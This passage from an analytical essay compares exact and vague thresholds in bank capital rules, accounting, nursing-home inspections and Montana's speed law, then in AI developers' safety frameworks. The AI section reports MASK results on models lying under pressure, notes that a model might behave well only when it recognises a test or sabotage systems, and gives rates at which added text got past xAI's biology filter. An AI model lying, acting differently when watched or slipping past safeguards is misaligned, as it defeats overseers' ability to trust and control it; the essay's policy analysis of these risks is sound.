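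This penalty was weak. Suppose a bank estimates its one-day VaR at $100 million. Converting that to ten days usually means multiplying by the square root of ten, or 3.16, and the base multiplier of three then brings the capital requirement to $949 million. If the bank reports $75 million instead, it needs only $712 million. Even if its losses then exceed the reported VaR often enough to raise the multiplier to four, the requirement only returns to $949 million. In capital terms, the heaviest penalty only cancels a 25% understatement, and it arrives later, when the bank may find capital easier to raise. Regulators also look more closely at banks whose losses exceed their VaR too often, which adds to the penalty.

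Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013 by 16 large banks. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 days of excess losses per quarter. The overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but the models were too cautious in quiet years and failed in the crisis. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that.

The failures were concentrated in banks whose capital had recently fallen, although markets were so volatile in those years that models built in good faith would have failed too. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more days of excess losses in the next quarter, after allowing for the bank's usual record and for conditions that affected all banks in that quarter. Taking bigger gambles when capital is short wouldn't produce this pattern, because an accurate model would raise the reported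 VaR along with the risk.

Banks just above the regulators' limit of four days of excess losses also had almost five times as many such days in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five such days may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but its model is unlikely to be five times worse. Begley and colleagues suggest that a bank over the limit already bears much of the burden of extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose by underreporting further.

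A bank could lower its VaR without making up any numbers, for example by assuming calmer markets. When banks had less equity, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods, and that reported risk varied with the type of simulation and the length of the historical record. Each of these choices can be defended on technical grounds, so a supervisor would find it hard to call any of them a breach.

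### JPMorgan's new model

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how one bank changed its risk model. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its internal limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new VaR model, and the office's figure fell from $132 million to $66 million.

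The traders were then back under the limit and kept adding to their positions, which eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The new model depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand and contained a calculation error that made markets look calmer than they were. The bank withdrew the model in May and went back to the old one.

JPMorgan's risk limit was always an exact number, but the bank halved its measured risk by changing the calculation. A developer could similarly lower a model's score against a capability threshold by switching to a different set of questions or running the model differently. A commitment with a numerical trigger should therefore specify how the company will measure capability, and require it to report results from the old and new methods side by side whenever it changes the method.

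### Honest models with too little data

Even a bank with no wish to underreport can get a bad answer from a complicated model. Statisticians divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its answer changes from one sample of data to another. A simple rule usually has more bias because it ignores information. A flexible model has less bias but more variance, because it fits the random variation in its sample. Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with a year of London temperatures. With only 30 noisy observations, a cubic curve predicted the whole year best. A curve of degree 10 could fit the 30 points more closely, but it predicted the year less accurately than a quadratic.

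They then tested capital rules in a similar way. They used the default records of corporate bonds between 1920 and 2011 to simulate 100 long histories for a loan portfolio like those of large British banks. One simulated bank estimated default probabilities from the previous five years and put them into the Basel II formula. Its losses exceeded its capital in about 1% of years, ten times as often as the formula allows. Losses never exceeded capital under either set of fixed weights.

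The model did badly because defaults come in bursts. After several quiet years the estimated default probabilities were low, so required capital was low when the next burst arrived. After the burst, required capital was high, although the bank no longer needed it. Five years of data were too few, and the simulated bank needed roughly 20 years to reach the intended failure rate.

The main test favored fixed weights because the model required only about two thirds as much capital on average. But fixed weights still did better when Aikman and colleagues adjusted them to require the same average capital as the model. The model did better for the riskiest loans because it required at least twice as much capital as the 1988 weights. Losses on those loans exceeded capital in 6% of years under the model, against 30% under the 1988 weights.

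The model performed much better with a crude floor that stopped a bank from using a probability of default below half the long-run historical average. Losses then exceeded capital only for the riskiest loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under fixed weights. The simulation assumes that banks report honestly, so it supports a floor under model estimates even where no bank manipulates them.

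### The leverage ratio in the financial crisis

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested whether the leverage ratio, which uses no risk weights, would have given better warning of the 2007–2009 crisis than risk-weighted ratios. They ran regressions on about 100 large banks to see which measures from the end of 2006 predicted failure. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor, but the risk-weighted ratio was not. According to the Bank's summary of the paper, Haldane recommends giving the leverage ratio equal standing with risk-weighted ratios and being more sceptical of banks' models. He still favoured standards, but wanted a smaller rulebook and more reliance on the judgement of experienced supervisors.

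Aikman and colleagues extended the test to 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion of assets. They counted 42 as having failed by the end of 2009, including many that stayed open only with government help. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated the failures from the survivors. The score in the table is the percentage of failed banks that the cutoff caught, minus the percentage of surviving banks that it wrongly flagged. A perfect measure would score 100 and a useless one 0.

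| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core capital / total assets (leverage ratio) | 3.5% | 4.7% | 40 |
| Core capital / risk-weighted assets | 7.9% | 8.3% | 22 |
| Market value of shares / total assets | 8.1% | 11.9% | 40 |
| Market value of shares / risk-weighted assets | 16.8% | 21.1% | 30 |

The first two measures use the same capital and differ only in whether they weight assets by risk, as do the last two. In both pairs, the measure without weights did better. The Swiss bank UBS shows how the weights could mislead. The market value of its shares was large compared with its risk-weighted assets, but its leverage ratio was only 1.7%, and it later needed substantial help from the Swiss authorities.

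The leverage ratio still made many errors. Its best cutoff, 4.15%, caught 74% of the banks that failed but also flagged 35% of those that survived. It missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a leverage ratio of 5.6% and failed partly because of its subprime mortgages. The researchers chose each cutoff with hindsight, which makes every measure look better than it would have in 2006.

### Limits of the comparison

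The risk-weighted ratios in this test used the fixed weights of the 1988 Accord, so the test shows only that the leverage ratio, which has no risk weights, did better than ratios with a few crude ones. It didn't compare the leverage ratio with ratios based on banks' internal models. The evidence against those models comes from the studies of underreporting and from the simulation.

All 116 banks also went through the same crisis. Many of them had borrowed heavily to buy assets that seemed safe, and the leverage ratio is well suited to detecting this because it counts assets the same however safe they seem. It would be much less useful in a crisis that began with banks making openly risky loans. Aikman and colleagues warn that future crises may be different, and consider risk-weighted ratios an important complement to the leverage ratio.

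The most serious objection is that most banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement in 2006. They had spent years arranging their business to look good on the risk-weighted ratio, and had much less reason to do so for the leverage ratio. In a fair comparison, banks would have the same incentive to look good on both. American banks did have a leverage requirement, and among them the leverage ratio predicted failure less well. They are only part of the sample, but this is what we would expect from Goodhart's law, as is banks' later habit of shrinking their balance sheets around reporting dates.

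The crude measure's good record is therefore partly due to banks having had less reason to manipulate it. That suggests keeping some measures for monitoring only, with no automatic consequences, so that they stay informative about the measures that do carry consequences.

### Capital rules in 2026

Regulators have kept both kinds of measure and put limits on the models. Models had reduced the risk weight on mortgages to as little as 5% at some European banks, and Sweden and Norway responded early with minimum weights of 25% and 35%. The final version of Basel III contains a more general limit, called the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets under its models can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under standard weights. If the standard weights require €8 billion of capital and the bank's models require €4 billion, the bank needs €5.8 billion.

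The European Union began applying the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is raising it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom's version of the rules is due to start in January 2027. Both also have a minimum leverage ratio. It is 3% in the EU and 3.25% for large British banks, which leave deposits at the central bank out of the calculation.

The United States makes its largest banks calculate their capital requirements using both risk models and standard weights, and meet the higher one. In November 2025, the federal banking agencies completed a rule that relaxed the extra leverage requirement for these banks. The agencies argued that the requirement had become a binding constraint for some of them and discouraged them from holding and trading safe assets such as government bonds, much as the Basel Committee had warned in 1988. In March 2026, the agencies proposed a package of changes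 to capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's article published by Columbia Law School.

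## How people apply precise and vague criteria: experiments and inspections

Bankers have exploited both exact thresholds, such as the one between a 364-day credit line and a longer one, and the discretion that risk models gave them. Their record doesn't show how often people read a vague criterion in their own favour, or whether two people applying a precise one will agree. Direct comparisons are scarce. A UK government review of goals-based and rules-based regulation found little systematic research on the two, and noted that regulators usually mix them. The most useful evidence comes from experiments, auditors' recollections, repeated inspections of nursing homes, and a Montana speed law that set no numerical limit.

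### Self-serving interpretation

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, adds findings from psychology to the economic comparison of rules and standards. One is the self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous information to one's own advantage. He describes experiments in which participants all read the same facts about a lawsuit and believed the facts favoured whichever side they played. People can therefore misread a vague criterion without intending to cheat.

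Korobkin expects self-serving drivers to think their own speed is reasonable, so a vague limit would lead to more unwitting violations and less excessive caution than the economic models predict. In the earlier example from Calfee and Craswell's model, the right level of risk was 3%, a court's limit was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4%, and the business was overcautious. If the business instead convinces itself that the limit lies between 2% and 10%, it sees only a 12.5% chance of liability at the right level of risk, and the same formula predicts that it will be careless.

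In court, hindsight bias can counteract self-serving bias. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, so judges and juries may apply a standard too strictly. An AI company deciding whether to release its own model has no accident to look back on, so it is exposed to self-serving bias without hindsight bias to offset it.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, argue that ambiguous rules give people "wiggle room" to bend the rules in their own interest, and that violations can spread quickly when compliance requires sacrifice. But vague wording doesn't always reduce compliance. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards differed in their effects only when the people in their experiments had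 information about the relevant social norms.

Social norms could matter a lot in an industry with a few companies that watch one another. Korobkin points out that a standard based on normal business practice is easy to follow, because a company only has to look at what its competitors do. If one AI developer interprets a phrase such as "significantly help" in its own favor and releases its model, its rivals may adopt the same interpretation. The experiments tested individuals, so they can't show how strong this effect would be among companies. A company's decision may pass through several committees, which could correct a biased interpretation or reinforce it.

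### Accounting standards

Earnings management is the practice of choosing transactions or accounting methods for their effect on reported profit. How managers do this depends partly on how the accounting rules are worded, as leases show. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life has in effect bought it with borrowed money, and investors would want to see the debt. One test in a former American rule treated a lease as a purchase if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. An eight-year lease on a machine with a ten-year life therefore put the debt on the balance sheet, but a seven-year lease could keep it off. Under a vaguer standard, a lease counts as a purchase if it transfers "substantially all" the risks and rewards of ownership, and a manager and an auditor can argue about whether it does.

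Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm about times when they believed a client was trying to manage earnings, and the auditors described 515 attempts. Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to fit the wording when the standard was precise, and to leave the transaction alone and rely on a favourable judgement when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction when managers had structured transactions under precise standards or relied on judgement under imprecise ones. They also demanded corrections more readily from small clients.

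Vague standards therefore didn't stop earnings management, and managers mostly changed their technique. The survey can't show which kind of standard allowed more earnings management, because auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed. Auditors are probably more likely to miss a plausible reading of vague wording than a lease that ends just short of the limit.

Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same transaction. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found that finance executives reported less aggressively under a less precise standard. Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, got a similar result with 96 accounting students when they had a motive to report aggressively. As *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* notes, this contradicts the common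 expectation that managers will manipulate less when rules leave less to their judgment.

A likely explanation is that exact wording makes managers' choices easier to defend. A manager who signs a lease for 74% of a machine's life can point to the rule, while one who stretches the meaning of "substantially all" has to persuade an auditor, and perhaps later a regulator or a court.

*The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* predicts the opposite. When aggressive reporting pays, it expects imprecise rules to amplify people's biased reasoning, much as the ambiguous facts did in the lawsuit experiments. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the manager expects a challenge. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers an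 incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet, then varied both the standard and the kind of auditor. They treat the restraint on managers as a joint effect of the two.

This limits how far the accounting results apply to an AI company that interprets its own safety threshold. The executives who were cautious under a vague standard worked in a profession where other people examine the accounts. An AI company with no auditor or regulator to persuade can interpret a vague threshold just as freely, but lacks the main reason those executives had to be cautious.

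### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had several hundred federal standards, and state rules brought the total to more than a thousand for most inspectors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared how consistently inspectors applied the two sets. They had expected the Australian standards to be far too vague to apply reliably.

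In 50 Australian homes, an experienced nurse did her own inspection at the same time as the government's team. She and the team weren't allowed to discuss the standards, and they then separately rated each one as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of homes. The reliability coefficient for total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

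American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes, but they counted only the problems that at least one team cited. The table presents the results on that basis.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Share of cited problems that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | About 9% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |
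| Australia | 50 | None | About 75% |

The figures for Tennessee and Australia are conversions. For every 100 citations the first Tennessee team made, the second team made 200 and repeated 25 of the first team's, so the two teams shared 25 of 275 distinct citations. The average Australian home in the study failed 13 of the 31 standards. If two raters agreed on 88% of the standards, they would differ on about four and share roughly 11 of the 15 failures they cited between them.

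The comparison would be misleading without this conversion. If the Wisconsin teams checked 500 standards in each of 20 homes, they made 10,000 judgements and disagreed on about 400. Counted the Australian way, they agreed 96% of the time, almost always because both teams had marked a standard as met.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that all the studies had small samples and flaws. They also suspect that Australian inspectors from different states would have agreed less, since each pair in their study came from the same state. But the gap between Australia and two of the three American studies is too large for rough conversions to explain.

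### How long lists create discretion

The researchers watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why the broad standards did better. American inspectors couldn't keep a thousand rules in mind, so they forgot some completely and cited others out of habit. The problems a team found also depended on its members' professions, with pharmacists finding pharmacy problems and nurses finding nursing problems.

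Lawmakers had added specific rules to reduce inspectors' discretion, but the long list of rules increased it. When inspectors saw something wrong, they searched the list for a rule to cite. They could often choose between a minor rule and a serious one, or cite both, depending on how hard they thought the home was trying. The team leader then ticked "met" for all the remaining standards without reading them. One team found food problems that looked too serious to investigate properly in the time it had, so it marked every dietary standard as met and left the problems for a dietitian who came two weeks later.

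Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards, and the procedure required them to. They listed the good and bad evidence on each one and explained their ratings to the home's managers. If they lacked evidence on a standard, they had to collect it.

Specific instructions for inspectors also made gaming easier. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. As American administrators put it, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Australian managers had no such instructions to prepare for, so they had to think about what residents would tell the inspectors.

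The Australian list was also far shorter, so these results don't prove that vague words are more reliable than exact ones. In an earlier Wisconsin project, pairs of professionals rated the quality of care with a reliability of 0.78 using 11 criteria, which suggests that a short list itself helps. Nobody has run a fairer test of wording, which would compare 31 broad standards with 31 exact rules.

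Inspectors can also agree with each other and be wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems in the initial visits because they didn't look that closely. They agreed when applying broad standards partly because they examined only what was fairly easy to see.

The American experience is a reason to avoid very long lists of specific tests in safety frameworks. If a company runs 300 tests with no fixed way to combine the results, its staff have to decide which results matter. They can then find support for almost any conclusion, even though every test is exact.

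### Montana's daytime speed law

For three years in the 1990s, Montana had no numerical speed limit for cars in the daytime. After Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, the state went back to a 1955 law. The law, as given in Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead. People generally called this the "reasonable and prudent" limit.

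In March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then ticketed him. The weather was clear, there was hardly any traffic, and Stanko's sports car was almost new, but the road was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. The officer thought 85 was too fast but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the case reached the state's highest court, the attorney general couldn't name a speed either. He confirmed that about 190 officers were enforcing the law by their own judgement, with no specific guidelines about when a speed became illegal.

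In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), four of the Montana Supreme Court's seven judges ruled that this part of the law was unconstitutionally vague. Drivers couldn't tell from it when they were breaking the law, and police, judges and juries had to decide case by case how fast was too fast. The list of factors didn't solve the problem because the factors had no weights. The majority added that drivers would have to calculate sight distances and stopping distances themselves, a job highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign.

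The calculation is difficult. At 85 miles per hour, a car covers about 125 feet per second. A driver who takes a second and a half to react, then brakes hard on a dry road, needs roughly 530 feet to stop. The majority could establish only that Stanko had a clear view for at least 249 to 374 feet, the distance at which the officer had followed without losing sight of him. Whether 85 was safe depended on how much further he could see at each hill, which he would have had to keep estimating as he drove.

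Two of the dissenting judges thought 85 was clearly unreasonable on a road with steep hills, sharp curves and farm traffic. The chief justice said drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years, although a numerical national limit had also applied for about half of them. The seven judges had the same record of a single drive and knew the exact speed, but they disagreed about whether it was clearly too fast.

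A day later, the court decided another case, *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). Police had caught Stanko driving over the crests of hills at 117 and 121 miles per hour, and a jury had convicted him of reckless driving both times. The court upheld the convictions, although the offence, driving with "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, was also vague. Stanko had testified that he wasn't reckless because he was used to high speeds from racing stock cars and had never had an accident. The court doubted that he was as skilled a driver as he believed.

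Together, the two cases suggest that people can agree on how a vague standard applies to extreme conduct but disagree about borderline conduct. A safety framework has to work for borderline models, because an AI developer can recognise an obviously harmless or obviously dangerous model without a carefully worded threshold.

The attorney general responded to the ruling by asking for a 75 mph limit on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). The legislature set a daytime limit of 75 mph in 1999 and raised it to 80 mph in 2015, according to STLE's *Reasonable and Prudent*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* reported that residents were also asking for more regulation, citing confusion over enforcement, rising speeds and slightly more deaths. Three years of data from one state are not enough to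 show that the law caused the increase in deaths.

Montana's drivers had a strong reason to challenge the vague law because it exposed them to punishment. When an AI company's voluntary commitment is vague, the people at risk are outsiders, who usually can't ask a court to strike it down.

### Companies that judge themselves

The closest thing to self-assessment in this research is an Australian study in which Braithwaite and Braithwaite asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own nursing homes soon after an inspection. On average, the directors gave the same rating as the inspectors for 92% of the standards, and the correlation between the two sets of total scores was 0.88. The directors also gave their homes higher scores than the inspectors did.

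The correlation measures whether directors and inspectors ranked the homes in a similar order, not whether they were equally strict, so it would be just as high if every director added two points. A little leniency does limited harm when there are 31 standards and inspectors will come back. It could decide the outcome when a company has to settle one close question about its own product, as Anthropic has had to do when judging whether a model had reached a capability threshold. The directors also had help that an AI company lacks. Inspectors had just visited, and 93% of Australian directors had taken a course on the standards.

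*Testing an expected utility model of corporate deterrence* found some evidence that nursing-home managers complied more when they thought violations were likely to be detected. Their expectations about punishment didn't predict compliance. If AI developers behave similarly, giving outsiders access to test results may increase compliance more than raising the fine for a violation.

A developer could also adopt the Australian procedure without making its thresholds more exact. For each threshold, it would list the evidence for and against the model having reached it, then explain its conclusion to outside reviewers who could demand more tests. The nursing-home results suggest that reviewers could apply even fairly vague wording consistently if they had only a few thresholds and had to discuss each one. But the reviewers would need to be financially independent of the developer, since the auditors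 in Nelson's survey were more willing to overrule small clients than large ones.

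## Numerical and descriptive thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

Most AI developers describe dangerous abilities in words, but METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that have relied heavily on benchmark scores. This section compares their frameworks with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show what happens to each kind of threshold once a company has a model it wants to release.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

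xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. It also had to keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK limit was xAI's only threshold for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

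MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains the procedure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks about the same matter separately to find out what the model believes. The score is:

dishonesty rate = questions where the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it / all questions

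A model can get a low dishonesty rate without being honest. If it has consistent beliefs on only 400 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts those beliefs on 300, its dishonesty rate is 30%, even though it lied on three quarters of the questions where it had a consistent belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, the 1,000 scenarios are public, so a developer could train a model on them.

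The larger problem is that the test has little to do with the harm. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A model could answer every question truthfully and still sabotage a computer system. It could also behave well only when it recognised that it was being tested, a possibility xAI acknowledged in the framework. The limit was also very loose, since a model that lied on 499 of the 1,000 questions would have passed.

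### What happened to the limit

xAI published these results over the following year:

| Model | Published | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
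| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The first model in the table missed xAI's limit by a wide margin, six days after the company published it. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That may well be right, but the framework had no exception for coding models, so xAI was applying a rule as if it were a standard.

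Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without reasoning first, and it was under the limit only with reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that an instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The model therefore had four scores, ranging from 21% to 63%, and the framework didn't specify which one counted. The card is inconsistent about whether the released model had such an instruction.

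The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points in either direction, so the same model could easily have failed on a different set. A company that took the limit seriously would have needed a safety margin.

The limit on restricted questions had a similar gap. The framework left open whether "1 out of 20" applied to ordinary users or to people trying to defeat the safeguards, who are the most likely to want a weapon. When xAI tested the filter that is supposed to block such questions before they reach Grok 4.1, it missed 3% of the biology questions when testers asked them plainly, but 20% when they added text designed to get past it. The model might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed.

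xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December 2025 framework, which it described as complying with California's SB 53. Then it changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and suggests that the model may have improved because it follows instructions better. The same change had a cost. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of test cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. The honesty score improved while the model became easier to misuse, and only the honesty score had a limit.

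By the end of June 2026, xAI had dropped both numbers. Under the framework it adopted that month, the decision to release a model reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the honesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score comes from MASK-Rectified, a new version of the test that doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

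The new grading is probably fairer, because an actor reading a script isn't lying. But xAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 include no score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to below 1% came from the new grading rather than from more honest models. JPMorgan similarly halved its measured risk by changing its risk model.

### Magic's trigger for starting work

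Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses its numerical threshold differently, as a trigger set at 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test made of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the model must write a program that produces the right output on a set of test cases. The benchmark's maintainers keep adding newly published problems so that models can't simply have memorised the answers.

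According to the policy text that METR quotes, once a model passes 50%, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops models much further or releases them. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. Passing 50% doesn't mean that Magic considers the model dangerous.

A model could score below 50% and still be dangerous, for example if it were poor at contest puzzles but good at planning laboratory work. A small coding model could score above 50% and be harmless, but that error would only lead to some unnecessary testing, as with a compute threshold used as a first filter. A crude number is therefore more defensible here than in xAI's framework, where xAI used one to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

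Magic's 50% trigger no longer marks a model near the frontier, because leading models were scoring above 70% by spring 2025. Adding new problems to the test also changes its difficulty, so 50% is an exact threshold only if the company fixes which problems count. METR lists Magic among the companies that hadn't yet trained and deployed a frontier model, and without a released model, outsiders can't check whether Magic has passed the trigger.

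Magic's descriptions of dangerous abilities contain numbers too. One cyber threshold is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another is a model that gives a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. These figures make the threat easier to picture, but nobody could check them by experiment, and deciding what counts as "substantial" still takes judgement.

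### The words OpenAI and Google DeepMind use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with High capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

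The table gives examples from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Threshold | Operative words | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | How much help is meaningful |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | How dangerous and how new the threat is |
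| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | How well defended a typical target is |
| Google DeepMind, weapons, level 1 | "expected harm at severe scale" | How likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation, level 1 | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | How large and how regular the change is |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning, level 1 | "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | What evidence would rule it out |

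Microsoft also uses descriptions, and defends them as offering "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. But some descriptions are much more precise than others, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could include other companies' models.

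Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with existing models, and a 6% chance with a new model. Measured against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the new model adds five percentage points. Measured against a baseline that includes existing models, it adds only one, which a company might not consider material. A series of such models could raise the chance to 20% without any of them crossing the threshold. Keeping the baseline at 2021 prevents this, and the threshold still tracks the harm just as closely.

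Google DeepMind's phrase "cannot rule out" is also useful, because it requires the company's researchers to treat a model as having reached the level unless they can show that it is below it. OpenAI has sometimes taken the same approach in practice. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI thus added safeguards in a doubtful case under a vague threshold, whereas xAI did not hold back a model that had clearly failed an exact one. These cases show that a company's willingness to apply a threshold can matter more than the threshold's wording, though two cases can't show which kind of threshold works better in general.

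### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

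The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to protect people if a model acts deceptively or sabotages its developer's work. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy, which it had concluded the model lacked.

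In the framework, long-range autonomy means the ability to act without human direction through a series of steps long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards fairly well. A model that can find software flaws but can't act alone for long is mainly dangerous in the hands of a human attacker, and safeguards against misuse address that danger.

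But OpenAI's reading made a firm requirement depend on long-range autonomy, which is much harder to measure. The text that METR quotes lists long-range autonomy among "research categories", which OpenAI either couldn't yet measure rigorously or didn't consider a direct risk on their own. OpenAI, which had both written and interpreted the text, acknowledged that it had no definitive test. It chose substitute tests and judged the results itself, relying also on the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that reviews the threat models behind the thresholds.

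OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. An amendment might have weakened the commitment, but the public could have seen and criticised the change. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when the complaint became public, so there was no immediate official interpretation of the text.

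### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned when Google had to keep a promise. At the White House in July 2023, Google and several other companies promised to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025). At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about their risk assessments. Neither the 2023 promise nor the 2024 one had a clear deadline.

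Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most capable model, but published no safety documentation at the time. Critics thought Google's promise to publish safety reports plainly applied, since millions of people could use the model and a report is most useful before they do. Google replied that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the safety documentation, called a model card, when the model became generally available.

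Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and a longer one later that month. The longer card reported that the model had reached an internal alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical capability level. Outsiders would have wanted to know that when the model was released in March. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

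Like Google, OpenAI relied on a word that the promises left undefined when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, because it didn't consider the model "frontier". Both disputes could have been avoided if the promises had stated exactly which releases counted and when the report was due. A publication deadline can be made exact with almost no loss, unlike a threshold for dangerous abilities.

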